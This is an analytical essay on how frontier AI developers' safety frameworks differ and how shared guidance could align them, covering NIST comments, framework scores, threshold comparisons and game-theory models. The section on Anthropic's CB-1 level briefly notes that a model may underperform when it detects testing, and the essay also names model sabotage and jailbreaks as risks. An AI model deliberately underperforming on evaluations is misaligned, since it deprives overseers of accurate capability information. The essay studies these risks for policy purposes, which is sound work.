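# How Shared Safety Practices for Frontier AI Are Developed and Made Consistent Across Developers

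## What industry groups claim about shared safety practice

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. The few companies that train these models have mostly written their own rules for keeping them from causing serious harm, and those rules differ. Industry groups argue that companies, governments and outside experts should develop safety practices together, and that government guidance could then make practices more consistent across companies.

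In a letter of 9 September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit that the largest AI developers support, commented on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could serve harmful ends as well as useful ones. The Forum closed by writing that "a multi-stakeholder approach which recognizes the evolving science of AI safety" would yield the most effective and robust practices. It also hoped that NIST's final text would aim to foster a more consistent approach across the field. The Forum could be right about how good practices develop but wrong about what a government document might do for them, or the reverse.

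### The terms of the debate

The Forum concentrates on severe risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and from advanced cyber attacks, as it told the White House in March 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). For instance, a model could help a novice do work that otherwise takes a trained virologist, or could find and exploit flaws in software that runs a power grid. Many researchers also worry that a model could act against the intentions of the people who run it.

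A developer usually sets out how it will identify, measure and reduce these risks in a published policy called a safety framework. Typically the company names the risks it will track and sets a capability threshold for each, a level of dangerous ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards. It then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. If a model reaches a threshold, the company either holds it back or adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security against theft of the model. Several companies wrote their frameworks to fulfil pledges they made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

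Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's own list of announcements. Those six were still the only members in March 2025. They included no Chinese developer and not Elon Musk's xAI, so even full agreement among members would have left out several companies with very capable models.

NIST's draft was guidance, a government document that recommends practices but requires nothing. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) describes the draft as voluntary best practices, published on 26 July 2024 as one of five products under President Biden's executive order on AI. A standard is more formal. It is a specification that a recognised standards organisation adopts under set procedures, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an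 organisation manages its AI systems. Bodies that issue guidance can also contribute to standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* explains that NIST runs a consortium of companies and researchers in which one group writes "zero drafts", early texts for submission to the standards process that the private sector leads. A code of practice is closer to law. It explains how a company can meet a legal duty, and a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies. The European Union has such a code for general-purpose AI models. A law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they helped develop it.

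In practice, these categories overlap. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 members, noted in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that legislators had begun to write NIST guidance into statutes, including Colorado's AI law, so a practice that NIST recommends may become a legal requirement. That possibility explains much of the caution in the industry's letters about NIST 800-1, which was itself non-binding.

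The office that wrote the draft has since changed its name twice. In 2024 it was the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST. On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that standards imposed in the name of national security would no longer limit innovators. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence"; Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order. By 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change seems to be mostly in wording. TechRadar's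 *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that, for now, the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still include guidelines, help with voluntary standards, and voluntary testing agreements with developers.

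### Two claims taken apart

The Forum called a multi-stakeholder process "most effective" without saying what it was being compared with. The alternative might be one developer writing safety practices alone, several developers writing them together in private, or a government agency writing them without developers. A multi-stakeholder process could easily be more effective than one of these and less effective than another.

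A practice can be "better" in several ways. It may be more accurate, meaning that tests built on it more often tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Involving many parties improves accuracy only if outsiders know things that the developer's staff do not, and if the drafting process gives that knowledge more weight than the preferences of whoever sends the most people to the meetings. A practice may also cover more risks, more kinds of model, and more of the companies that handle a model after its developer has released it. Companies may be more willing to follow a practice they helped to write, but the quickest way to get everyone to agree is to ask little of anyone, so wider uptake can reduce accuracy. Finally, a practice may be more legitimate because the people who bear the risk had a real say in it, though it could still be technically wrong.

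The Forum's sentence also combines the number of parties with revision as the science advances. A single developer can revise its framework every few months without consulting anyone, so frequent revision would be poor evidence for the value of involving many parties.

"Consistent" can also mean several things. Developers might share a vocabulary, thresholds, tests or safeguards, or they might reach the same outcome, so that a given model would be equally safe to release whoever had built it. Agreement at one of these levels does not guarantee agreement at the next. For example, developers might all use the term "marginal risk", the extra danger a model adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere, but measure it against different baselines. Suppose a novice completes a hazardous laboratory step 10% of the time with a search engine, 28% with AI models already on the market, and 30% with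 a new model. The increase is 20 percentage points if a developer compares the new model with the search engine, but only two if it compares the new model with the existing ones. Developers who use the same term and run the same test may well come to opposite decisions because they chose different baselines. Guidance that defined the term without setting the baseline would achieve very little.

NIST's draft advised developers not to widen access to a model until they had adequately managed the risk of misuse, but it left each organisation to judge adequacy by its own risk tolerance, a standard SIIA called subjective. Two companies could both follow this advice and reach different decisions, one releasing a model and the other withholding an equivalent one.

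The Forum uses the word differently again in its letter, asking in a footnote that the draft be consistent with other recent federal guidance, namely NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. Officials can make documents agree on their own, but the practices of rival companies will agree only if those companies adopt the text and interpret it the same way. That agreement is worth having only if the text is sound, because if every company uses the same flawed test, they will all miss the same danger.

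### The reasoning behind the claims

The Forum argued that the science is immature, with little good data on misuse and threats that keep changing. NIST conceded in the draft that methods for evaluating safeguards were "nascent", and that it is hard to judge the likelihood or severity of real harm from isolated tests. The Forum concluded that best practices must change as knowledge improves.

The difficulty remains two years later. In February 2025 the US centre and Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI, announced a partnership. Its first benchmark, published on 28 October 2026, has 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts', and models that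 identified a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases.

Few people dispute that the science is immature, but they draw different conclusions from it. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, saw the gaps in knowledge as a reason to wait. It wrote to NIST on 31 May 2024, about a plan for international AI standards, that standards bodies "should not get ahead of the science". SIIA said efforts to understand and reduce misuse were in their "infancy" and asked NIST to label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance for it existed. The Forum treats immature science as a reason to keep practices revisable, but it is about as good a reason to have fewer of them.

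A stronger argument for involving many parties is that no single party knows enough. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include leading AI developers, told NIST in early 2024 that its members lacked knowledge in some areas, such as testing whether a model would give out chemical, biological or nuclear weapons knowledge. Unclear legal risks had sometimes held up their red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and only government can clarify those risks. The Frontier Model Forum wanted microbiologists, virologists and others with laboratory experience to judge whether an imagined attack is feasible. Its 2025 comments added that the US government has expertise and intelligence on these weapons that exists nowhere else.

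This is an admission against interest, which makes it more credible than most of what lobby groups write. But it argues for including particular experts and gives no reason to include consumer groups, trade unions or the public, none of whom the Forum's 2024 letter mentions. A case for including them would have to rest on legitimacy, or on harms that a weapons specialist would not think to look for. It is also unclear how much the government side can still contribute. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

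The remaining argument concerns guidance documents that contradict each other. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NIST AI 800-1 Initial Public Draft* (2024) makes it more specifically than the Forum's letter, which was sent the same day. NTIA had just called for a marginal-risk standard for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, but NIST's draft did not adopt it. The Chamber feared "unnecessary fragmentation" and proposed a crosswalk, a point-by-point comparison of the two documents. The complaint has some merit, because a developer that had to satisfy both texts would not know which measure of risk to use. The Forum also raised marginal risk, as one of four detailed requests to NIST.

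### Where the associations part from the Forum

The other groups share the Forum's vocabulary, but several want something rather different. The Roundtable mainly associates consistency with voluntary, global standards. It wanted new federal frameworks to match the AI Risk Management Framework, and it wanted industry to lead the drafting with support from civil society, government and academia. It argued that including many parties helps standards gain acceptance, which is a claim about uptake in the terms set out above. Its examples do not establish more than that. It praised the AI Risk Management Framework as a successful collaboration because of the range of people who took part and the result's usefulness to developers, but it did not compare the framework with one made another way. It also praised the consortium that NIST had set up beside the AI Safety Institute. Two years later, when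 NIST renamed the consortium, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it had grown to about 280 members and that NIST had not published any record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

Individual companies want rules that work internationally because complying with a different set in each country is expensive. Axios reviewed their submissions to NIST in February 2024 and found that Google, IBM and Salesforce all asked for rules compatible with those of other countries. Amazon wanted NIST to build on existing technical standards, and Meta wanted it to fill gaps and otherwise rely on standards work already under way. OpenAI urged the government to work with outside specialists. Anthropic asked more narrowly for a robust, standardised benchmark for generative AI. Of the requests Axios picked out, this comes closest to calling for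 consistent tests.

In their letters, the groups also ask for both common terms and flexibility. CCIA wanted NIST to define red-teaming so that everyone would apply the guidance consistently, but it sensibly advised against checklists because attackers do not use them. SIIA called for harmonisation across jurisdictions but objected that the draft assumed too much uniformity among models, especially between those that a company keeps on its own servers and those that anyone can download. The Chamber, SIIA and TechNet, a network of technology executives, all complained that the draft neglected the businesses that deploy models or left their responsibilities unclear. These positions are compatible, since a company can reasonably want one rule book that treats different models differently. But "consistency" in these letters often means fewer conflicting demands on companies rather than equal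 protection from their models.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted NIST to make clear that developers need not publish their documents on misuse risk, because attackers could exploit them. The concern is real, but outsiders cannot check whether developers follow the same practices if they cannot see what those practices are.

In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies intended to launch their own standards body by early 2027. It would operate without government oversight. All three companies belong to the Forum, which in 2024 had looked to a government document for consistency.

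## How far developers' safety practices differ

A standards body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would start from three safety frameworks that already look alike in outline. How alike they are in substance depends on how they are compared. Researchers have counted the elements that frameworks share, scored frameworks against a common benchmark, and tried to convert their thresholds into the same unit.

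The simplest way to compare developers' safety policies is to count how many contain each element. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, catalogues the contents of twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures from that catalogue's December 2025 edition. Nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds, nine had rules on how often to evaluate models, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had some mechanism for holding the company to account. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also records that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, although most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary.

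These counts make developers look fairly consistent, but a count gives a firm rule and a vague one the same credit.

### Scoring twelve frameworks against one benchmark

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to score the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They took the criteria from an earlier paper that adapts risk management practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking to frontier AI.

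The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Risk identification is how a developer finds the dangers it should worry about. Risk analysis and evaluation is how much risk it will accept and how it measures whether a model exceeds that. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks. A framework scored 0% on a criterion that it never mentioned, 50% for decent but incomplete detail, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We may" earned less than "we will". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, two more checked the results for consistency, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores. In per cent, the results were:

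| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 28 | 13 | 7 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 |
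| NVIDIA | 16 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Median | 18 | 20 | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| Best of peers | 54 | 75 | 54 | 39 | 47 |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the bottom row by combining the highest score that any developer achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than the leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

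The study's most useful measure of inconsistency is the 36-point gap between the median and the best-of-peers score, since the two would be equal if all twelve frameworks were identical. It probably overstates the inconsistency somewhat, because taking the highest of twelve subjective marks on every criterion also picks up some generous marking. The gap is widest in governance, at 55 points, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators, which have long had risk committees and internal auditors, whereas nobody may yet have good methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI.

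Some of the low marks reflect practices that no developer had adopted. None had a process for discovering kinds of risk that it was not already tracking. None stated a numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals. Several said how bad an outcome would make a risk unacceptable, but none said how probable that outcome would have to be. Their definitions of a severe outcome also differ greatly. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

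The scores rate written frameworks, so a company that ignored its detailed framework would outscore one with strong internal practice and a thin framework. They also don't measure how good a commitment is, since a developer earns credit for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. The ranking also depends on the choice of criteria. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, but Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because they counted only what frameworks commit to and left out safety research and reports on individual models. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning so that anyone can check the scores, but the ranking deserves little weight.

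Total scores are a poor guide to whether developers follow the same practices. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16%, but NVIDIA scored nearly three times as high as xAI on safeguards and monitoring, and xAI scored twice as high as NVIDIA on risk analysis. Low scores also don't show that practices differ, since twelve developers that all followed the same weak practice could still score 18%.

The frameworks also keep changing. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the company's decision to drop its pledge to pause unilaterally. While the study was under way, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress, but its new version referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company gave a clear reason.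 Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that internal practice may not have weakened, but Google DeepMind's change removed a number that outsiders could have checked.

### Tiers, timing, margins and safeguards

Nine of the twelve developers track between two and four areas of risk, mostly drawn from the same short list: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They differ more in how many levels they set within each area. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, which call for different responses. Google DeepMind mostly had a single "critical capability level" for each danger until 17 April 2026, when it added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas (Google DeepMind, 2025, as updated). A company with only one level has no formal earlier stage at which to prepare for reaching it.

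How often developers promise to evaluate their models varies even more. Stelling and colleagues gave full marks for evaluation frequency only to Anthropic, whose policy, in the version they scored, based the schedule on both elapsed time and growth in computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to evaluate every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate at least every six months, to catch improvements made after a model's initial training. Seven developers scored 10% or less on frequency. METR had found rules on frequency in nine of twelve policies, so several of those rules must be very loose.

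Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need a safety margin because a model may gain a dangerous ability sooner than its developer expects. Some companies have in effect created one by acting before they had proof of danger. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the previous international report, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. This is some of the better evidence that the leading developers' practices are consistent, though the consistency comes more from how they responded to uncertainty than from similar wording in their policies.

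Developers tend to make firm commitments on safeguards for abilities that models already have, but vague ones for the next level up. Anthropic described its second tier of protections in detail, but much of its third tier only by the results it should achieve. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" without promising to use them, and Google DeepMind listed measures that it "may include". Amazon described its security against theft in nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses, while xAI said only that its security was appropriate.

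### Converting thresholds into a common unit

Anterola and colleagues tackled a narrower problem in July 2026: whether the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mark the same point. By harmonisation they mean a common minimum and a shared way to measure it, with every company free to be stricter. For misuse, they convert each threshold into expected harm. For each type of attack, this is

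expected annual harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They calculate the figure with and without AI, add up the differences across all types of attack, and multiply the total by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and can be higher for weights that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. The same model can therefore be acceptable under one form of release and unacceptable under another, which a threshold based only on capability would not account for.

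OpenAI's High level for cyber attacks depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's level depends on the result, specifically whether the model helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues judge that the two levels describe roughly the same danger, although a model could reach OpenAI's before Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It had left the question open in 2025 and dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026.

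One proposal bases a minimum on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The budget matters because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. To guard against a fluke, the rule would apply only if the lower bound of a standard statistical measure, the Clopper–Pearson interval, were above zero. But that bound is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so the test adds no protection. The rule would need to require a lower bound above some positive figure, and someone would have to choose and defend that figure, which the proposal was intended to avoid.

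Two models released in April 2026 show why a shared minimum might matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed it as High, added safeguards and restricted some access to trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but no formal safeguard requirement followed because Anthropic had no threshold that would trigger one. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but outsiders had no stated rule to hold it to.

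The dollar figures are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime losses of $500 billion. To keep the increase below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Actual losses could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the release factors are the researchers' guesses, and the estimate leaves out how AI helps defenders. They present the numbers as an illustration, and their proposed minimum does not depend on them.

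**Automated AI research.** The worry is that AI could speed up its own development faster than anyone can make it safe. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation, so that one year brings two years' worth. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's threshold therefore amounts to one extra year of progress. OpenAI's amounts to the same if "several" means three, since three months at five times the speed bring 15 months' worth of progress. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold amounts to two extra years.

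Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of five times the trend rate of progress for at least three months, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of this index, up from 145 for a model released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the trend of about 16, so it did not cross the threshold. However, a company could progress at three times the trend for a whole year without crossing it, and so gain two extra years of progress, twice the gain in Anthropic's own definition. A threshold on accumulated progress would include this case.

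The paper divides a biological weapons attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. If the laboratory and delivery work together succeeded one time in a thousand, a model that raised success at the planning stage from 45% to 90% would double the overall chance but leave it below one in a thousand. The paper warns that this is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage and because laboratory automation is lowering the physical barriers.

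They can specify what a threshold for biology would need, but they do not propose a working minimum. Current tests mainly measure knowledge, and no test is at once hard enough to tell the best models apart, confirmed by several parties, and broad enough to cover the whole process. Sophisticated attacks are also so rare that there is almost no record to check estimates against. One version of the threshold would apply if the chance of a successful attack more than doubled in at least a tenth of simulated scenarios, mainly because of help with the physical and hands-on stages. Nobody has yet gathered the expert estimates that such a simulation requires.

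### One biological capability in three frameworks

All three companies have a capability level for models that can help someone with basic scientific training produce a known biological weapon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach in May, when it issued a separate document for Californian and EU rules. In August, however, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Anterola and colleagues compared slightly older versions of Anthropic's policy (3.2) and Google DeepMind's framework (3.0).

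Anthropic would place the model at CB-1, its level for chemical and biological weapons that are not novel. In May 2025 it provisionally declared, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed this level, and it has kept later models there. No fixed test triggers the level. Version 3.2 instead calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophe. Some of the evidence comes from trials comparing the laboratory plans people write with and without the model. Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so the differences may be noise, and a model may underperform if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it is hard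 to be confident whether a model passes CB-1.

The safeguards that followed in 2025, a package called ASL-3, had to make it highly unlikely that people with realistic resources could consistently get dangerous help from the model. They also included tighter security against theft. Version 3.4 has sections on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with external review, and puts its notes on the ASL packages in an appendix. Reaching a level now appears less closely tied to applying a set package.

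OpenAI would call the same model High, which it defines as giving "novice" actors meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI tests for this with written questions about each stage of making a weapon, tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and experts who try to extract dangerous help. GPT-5 did so well on the written questions that they could no longer separate one strong model from another. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the definition but treated it as High, and did the same with GPT-5.5.

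At the High level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that resist jailbreaks, usage monitoring, restriction of some abilities to vetted users, and independent security audits. The company has since tightened its internal process. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release.

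Google DeepMind would check whether the model had reached "CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level 1". Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches this level if, in reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale. The company runs early-warning tests, then makes a broader assessment that includes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In November 2025 it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level. If a model did, Google DeepMind would use a scale from the research institute RAND to decide how well to protect it against theft, and would choose further safeguards from a list of options. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a heightened "Security Level 2+" in the latest version but finds that the framework still relies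 on internal judgment, with little external accountability.

Developers might well differ in how they classify a model that was excellent at planning but gave little help in the laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI have acted when they could not rule the danger out. Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, which could stay low as long as the laboratory work remained hard. Even so, a lower classification does not necessarily mean weaker protection, since Google DeepMind was among the three developers that added biological safeguards as a precaution in 2025.

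### Which differences matter

Many of the differences are only in wording. CB-1, High and CBRN uplift level 1 are names for nearly the same ability, and a shared glossary would resolve most of the differences between them. The companies seem to have similar people in mind when they write "low to medium resourced" and "novice", although the terms are not quite equivalent, since a well-funded beginner and an expert with little money need different kinds of help. The thresholds for automated research also agree closely, provided OpenAI confirms that "several months" means three.

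Whether a company has a threshold for a danger at all matters much more, as the two models of April 2026 showed. Developers differ more at the top of the scale, where Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent at Anthropic or Google DeepMind to OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attacks. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, so developers now lack a common rule for abilities that already exist.

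The frameworks also measure marginal risk from different baselines. OpenAI compares biological risk with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline is fixed. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so its baseline rises whenever any developer releases a more capable model. If each of ten successive models helped novices two percentage points more than the one before, OpenAI would count a 20-point increase by the tenth, while Meta might count only two points each time and never reach its threshold.

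Perhaps the most important difference is what a company does when its tests are inconclusive, as tests for biological risks usually are. A developer that adds safeguards unless it can rule out the danger will protect a model that a developer waiting for proof of danger would release without them, even if both use the same threshold.

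## Why developers diverge and when guidance alone can bring them together

When tests are inconclusive, two careful companies can disagree in good faith about whether to add safeguards. They may also disagree because they fear different attacks, sell different products or take different legal advice, and because a cautious company may lose business to a less cautious one. Government guidance can address some of these causes much better than others.

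### Differences without bad faith

A threat model is a developer's account of who might cause harm with an AI model, and how. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. A jailbreak that anyone could copy was more likely than theft to lead to such widespread use, so the few employees able to steal the model added little to the risk. A company that mainly feared a single theft by a hostile government would have guarded against those employees.

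Companies also revise their lists of dangers. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy added sabotage by the model itself and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not explain the removal. They guess that the company now thinks these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

Developers disagree more because the evidence about risk is limited. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company's models pass most of its quick biology tests, but that this does not show the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

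A safeguard can also be far more burdensome for one company than for another. A filter that screens requests and answers, for instance, works only where the developer or a partner runs the model. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) the work such filters required even at a company that runs its own models. Staff had to build them into production systems, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions, and get partners on other platforms to run the same filters. A developer with many customers in biology would presumably find all this more burdensome than one with few.

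Legal caution mostly affects how developers organize their documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its voluntary policy and deals with statutory definitions, such as the one in California's frontier AI law SB 53, in separate documents. This keeps the policy focused on the risks Anthropic cares about most, but anyone comparing Anthropic with another developer has to work out which documents correspond.

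Guidance could reduce many of these differences. NIST could name the attackers that a safeguard should stop, set a baseline for marginal risk, and say what evidence would justify a given conclusion. Competition is a harder problem, because two developers may agree on all of these points and still not act on them.

### A safeguard that costs more than it returns

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a strict safeguard. A developer that adopts it loses 4 arbitrary units through expense, delay and lost customers, and lowers expected harm by 3 units for each developer. Each cell below lists A's result first.

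| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A is lax** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If only A is strict, A gains 3 and loses 4, for a net of −1, while B gains 3 and loses nothing. If both are strict, each gains 6 and loses 4, for a net of 2. Both developers prefer this to both being lax, which gives each of them 0. But A does better by being lax whatever B does, getting 3 instead of 2 if B is strict and 0 instead of −1 if B is lax. B faces the same choice, so both end up lax. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

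A developer always gains exactly 1 more by being lax, so a penalty above 1 is enough to hold an agreement and a smaller one is not. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to be above 2.

The penalty for cheating can also be the loss of a rival's cooperation. If the developers face the same choice with every new model, one that cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in each later round in which its rival refuses to cooperate. The prospect of this loss may keep both strict, provided each can see what the other does and expects the contest to continue. A developer that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead has much less to lose by cheating.

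Even if NIST published a perfect description of this safeguard and both developers agreed with all of it, they might still not adopt it. The description would help an inspector or a court recognise a violation, but someone would still have to impose a penalty.

### A safeguard that works only if both adopt it

Now suppose that a safeguard achieves nothing if only one developer adopts it, because an attacker whom one model refuses can use the other. If both developers adopt it, each gains 6 and gives up 4.

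| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| **A is lax** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

Once both developers are strict, neither wants to become lax, because its gain would fall from 2 to 0. But they can also get stuck with both being lax, because the first to become strict would lose 4 and gain nothing.

Here, each developer needs to be confident that the other will adopt the safeguard. If A thinks B will adopt it with probability *p*, A's expected payoff from adopting it too is 6*p* − 4, which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. A published common reference can raise that confidence without penalties, because each developer then knows what the other would be adopting and by when. Guidance can therefore solve a coordination problem, but it cannot by itself remove a conflict of interest.

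The result depends on developers counting the harm as their own. Suppose the public bears half of the harm and each developer ignores that half. When both are strict, each developer then gains 3 instead of 6 and ends at −1 after paying for the safeguard. Both would abandon the safeguard, however clear the guidance was.

### Which safeguards fit which game

Shared definitions, a common format for reporting incidents and an agreed baseline for marginal risk are closest to the second game. They take few resources to adopt, and a company gains little from them if no other company uses them.

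Filters against biological misuse partly share this problem, because a novice whom one model refuses can try another. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as writing that its framework will reduce risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection. Yet Anthropic added such filters without waiting for its rivals, at what it called reasonable cost, and some other companies added similar ones. Either the filters were worth having even if no other developer used them, or Anthropic cared enough about the remaining harm to add them anyway.

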